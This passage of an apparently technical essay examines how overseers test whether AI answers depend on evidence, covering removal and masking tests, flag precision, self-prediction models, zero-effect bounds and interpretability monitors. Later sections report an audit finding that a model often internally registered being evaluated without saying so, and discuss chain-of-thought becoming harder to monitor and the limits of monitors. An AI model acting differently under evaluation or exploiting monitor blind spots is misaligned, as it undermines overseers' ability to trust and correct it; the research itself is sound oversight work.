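**necessity of the reasoning = KL(answer given prompt and reasoning ‖ answer given prompt alone)**

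They expected a larger shift in Qwen3-8B, the model that disclosed hints more often, but its shift was smaller. They conclude that the measure is biased, but it may correctly measure something else. Reasoning can mention a hint openly and still be unnecessary, because the hint is still in the prompt and can supply the answer again. Their gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text, ranked the two models as expected. However, a random ranking of two models would also match the expected order half the time.

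### Masking the region a model cites

EVICT (Kotte, 2026) uses a removal test to decide whether a system should answer. A vision-language model answers a question about a document and marks the region that supports its answer. EVICT masks this region and repeats the question. If the answer stays the same, the system abstains, because the answer does not seem to depend on the evidence.

This decision requires a test of fact dependence, but masking one region tests only item necessity. If the document repeats the fact, the system may withhold a correct answer with a correct citation. According to Yuan and colleagues, Kotte lists this as a known failure, in which duplicated evidence "will spuriously signal evidence-independence". They also report that Kotte advises against using the test on chart questions, where most answers that survive masking are correct. One reason may be that the surrounding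 text often restates a chart's values.

Yuan and colleagues' masking experiment suggests how costly the failure could be. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers survived the mask 86.2% of the time when the fact had a copy, and 15.7% of the time when it had none. Suppose that a system gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and that every wrong answer survives the mask. This is the best case for EVICT, since it then withholds all the wrong answers:

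| | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Share of abstentions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fact has a copy | 13 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 61% |
| Every fact has a copy | 69 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 22% |
| Every fact has a copy, and the system also masks the copies it detects | 30 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 40% |

Abstaining on every question would be justified 20% of the time, so the test is almost useless in the second row. Masking the detected copies helps more for some models than for others. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 68.8% of correct answers still survived after masking, down from 93.8%.

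These figures depend on the model citing the right region. When Yuan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw a box around its evidence, only 18% of the 99 usable boxes overlapped any statement of the fact. Masking the wrong region leaves the evidence visible, so a correct answer is likely to stay the same, and EVICT will then withhold it. Yuan and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about how such systems perform in practice.

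EVICT can also accept an answer that it should withhold, if the answer is a guess that changes only because the mask disturbs the model. A random mask of equal area would help detect this. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) uses this control with questions about whether a named region of a retinal photograph contains hard exudates, deposits left by leaking blood vessels. A system like EVICT could accept an answer only if masking the cited region changes it and a random mask does not, but this would require a third run.

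### When flagging is worth the cost

An abstention is one way of flagging an answer as suspect. Whether a flag is worth raising depends on how often flags are right and on what the two kinds of error cost. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed problem cost c. In a group of answers where a share p have the problem, flagging them all costs 1 − p per answer, and flagging none costs p × c. Flagging is cheaper when 1 − p < p × c, which we can rearrange as:

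**p > 1/(1 + c)**

The share p is the *precision* of the flags. If the two errors are equally bad, c is 1 and precision has to exceed 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, precision only has to exceed 0.2.

In the experiment that changed values in retrieved passages, the best detector of answers from memory had a peak precision of 0.45, meaning that 45 of every 100 answers it flagged came from memory by the experiment's labels. If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, it is better not to use the detector, because it raises 55 false flags for every 45 answers it correctly flags. It becomes worthwhile once a miss is more than 55/45, or about 1.22, times as bad as a false flag.

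That is an easy standard to meet in medicine, where checking a citation might take a minute and an unsupported claim might harm a patient. But the labels partly measured how readily a model rejects a false date, so the flagged answers may not be the ones that worry the overseer.

The same formula applies to EVICT. When every fact has a copy and the system masks only the cited region, 22% of abstentions are justified, so abstaining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least about three and a half times as harmful as withholding a right one. Kotte's warning about charts also applies here. If most surviving answers are correct, precision is below 0.5, and abstaining does more harm than good when a wrong answer and a withheld right one are equally harmful.

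Precision also changes with the share of answers that have the problem. Suppose a detector flags half of the answers from memory and 5% of the others. If 8% of answers come from memory, its precision is 4/(4 + 4.6), or about 47%. If only 2% do, the same detector's precision falls to 1/(1 + 4.9), or about 17%. An overseer needs to estimate precision on the system's actual traffic, because a benchmark may contain a much larger share of problem cases.

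### Models trained to predict the effect of a removal

Instead of running a removal test, an overseer could ask the model what the result would be. Li and colleagues trained models to answer this question. They first ran Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with and without a random hint, then trained a copy of it to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. They also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B:

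| Model making the prediction about Qwen3-8B | Whole prediction correct | F1 score for predicting whether the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 44.4 |

The F1 scores average the results for changed and unchanged answers. Because the researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers of each, a rule that always predicted "unchanged" would score about 33. Untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time and did not do much better than this rule.

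Li and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage over Llama to *privileged access*, a model's ability to use its own internals to explain itself, but there may be a simpler explanation for this task. The copy began with the same weights as the original, so it can probably work out what the original would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama has to learn which questions Qwen3-8B gets wrong. The copy could therefore do better without any access to how the hint affected the original's answer.

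Even perfect predictions would be limited by the test that produced the training labels. For example, a model trained on single deletions of the two memos would learn to report that removing either one alone makes no difference. The labels are the same whether the model reads memo A or memo B, so they cannot teach it to report which one it used.

The predictions are also less accurate than the test, and are wrong about one time in six. Since the test needs only one more run of the model, there is little reason to use a prediction instead for a single known hint. Predictions might be more useful for screening a long document with many passages or combinations of passages, and the overseer could then run the test on the most suspicious ones. Li and colleagues did not try this, since each of their prompts contained one hint and the question identified it. They recommend checking such self-descriptions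 with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high, and warn that more accurate self-descriptions could lead overseers to rely on them too much.

### What a run of zero effects shows

Overseers often hope to find no effect. Suppose the bank changes the surname in 300 loan applications and no decision changes. If surnames really affected a share r of decisions, the chance of seeing no effect in n independent tests would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to:

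**upper limit on r = 3/n**

With 300 tests, the limit is 1%, or 10,000 decisions in a million applications. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the bank would need 30,000 tests that all show no effect.

The tests also have to be independent. If the bank took ten applications and tried 30 surnames on each, it might have learned little more than from ten tests, for which the exact limit is 26%.

Redundancy weakens the result further. If a test can detect only a share s of the real effects, the limit rises to 3/(s × n). In the masking experiment with repeated facts, 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers depended on the fact, but masking only the official region changed four of them. With s = 4/20 = 0.2, 300 zeros would give a limit of 5% instead of 1%. The bank has a similar problem if its real concern is ethnicity. First names and postcodes can carry much of the same information as surnames,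 so the bank would have to change all three together.

Finally, the limit applies only to the kind of inputs that the bank sampled, so a test on three hundred mortgage applications does not show how the model handles business loans. The bank can fix this by sampling business loans too, but an overseer cannot sample inputs that nobody has thought of or that are too dangerous to try.

The problem is worse if a model can distinguish tests from real use, because it may then behave differently in each. The digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes evidence of this ability from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The audit used *natural language autoencoders*, in which one model turns internal activations into text and another reconstructs the activations from that text. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the text suggested more than 5% of the time that Opus was aware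 of being evaluated. In 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned this in its output.

### When an overseer needs the mechanism

An overseer who wants to predict behaviour on untested inputs needs a mechanistic conclusion, or must assume that the model will keep behaving as it did in the tests. In the two-memo example, model P reads memo A whenever it is there. Model R compares the memos, then copies the figure from B if they agree and from A if they conflict. Both models give the same answers under every deletion and substitution described earlier. If the system will only ever receive these inputs, the overseer does not need to distinguish P from R. But if it later receives three memos, or memos in different currencies, P and R may behave differently, and the overseer cannot tell how from their earlier answers.

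To tell them apart, a researcher would have to intervene inside the model while it reads the original memos:

1. Find the internal states that carry each memo's figure. A newly trained probe can check whether removing a state really removes the figure or leaves a copy elsewhere.
2. Run the model on a version in which memo B says 50, and save what the last step, which produces the answer, reads from memo B.
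3. Run the model on the original memos and insert the saved value at the last step only. R should now answer 50, while P should still answer 40.
4. Insert random values of similar size as a control, to check that the change is not just a reaction to the disturbance.

The result depends on where the researchers insert the value. If they insert it before R compares the memos, R will detect a conflict and copy 40 from memo A, just as P does. They therefore need to know roughly how the model is organised before they can tell from the experiment which memo the model used.

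Even then, the result covers only one kind of input. To justify a prediction about three memos, the researcher would have to show that the same parts of the model do the same job on several kinds of input. The researcher would also have to use that finding to predict the model's answers to new kinds of input before running them. Each successful prediction makes the next one more credible, although a rare input might still trigger a different process.

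Researchers cannot yet do this reliably for a whole frontier model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, which has proved difficult, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar move by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems.

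According to Lindsey, turning internal activity into text is proving easier than fully explaining the mechanism. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. One reason for caution is that, in the audit of Opus, the method also found signs of evaluation awareness about 4% of the time in ordinary use, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is only slightly higher than the background. Better evidence came from experiments where measured awareness shifted as predicted when the researchers steered the model's internal states or made the evaluations more realistic.

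Lindsey's team wants better internal monitors partly because it expects models' written reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Less informative reasoning would weaken the part of a planted-hint test that checks whether the model discloses the hint. Comparing answers with and without the hint would still work, because it does not depend on what the model writes before answering.

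With internal tools, as with removal tests, a negative result is much less informative than a positive one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". If a monitor reading a model's activations finds a plan to deceive the user, and further experiments confirm it, the overseer has a reason to act. If the monitor finds nothing, the model may have no such plan, or the monitor may have missed it.
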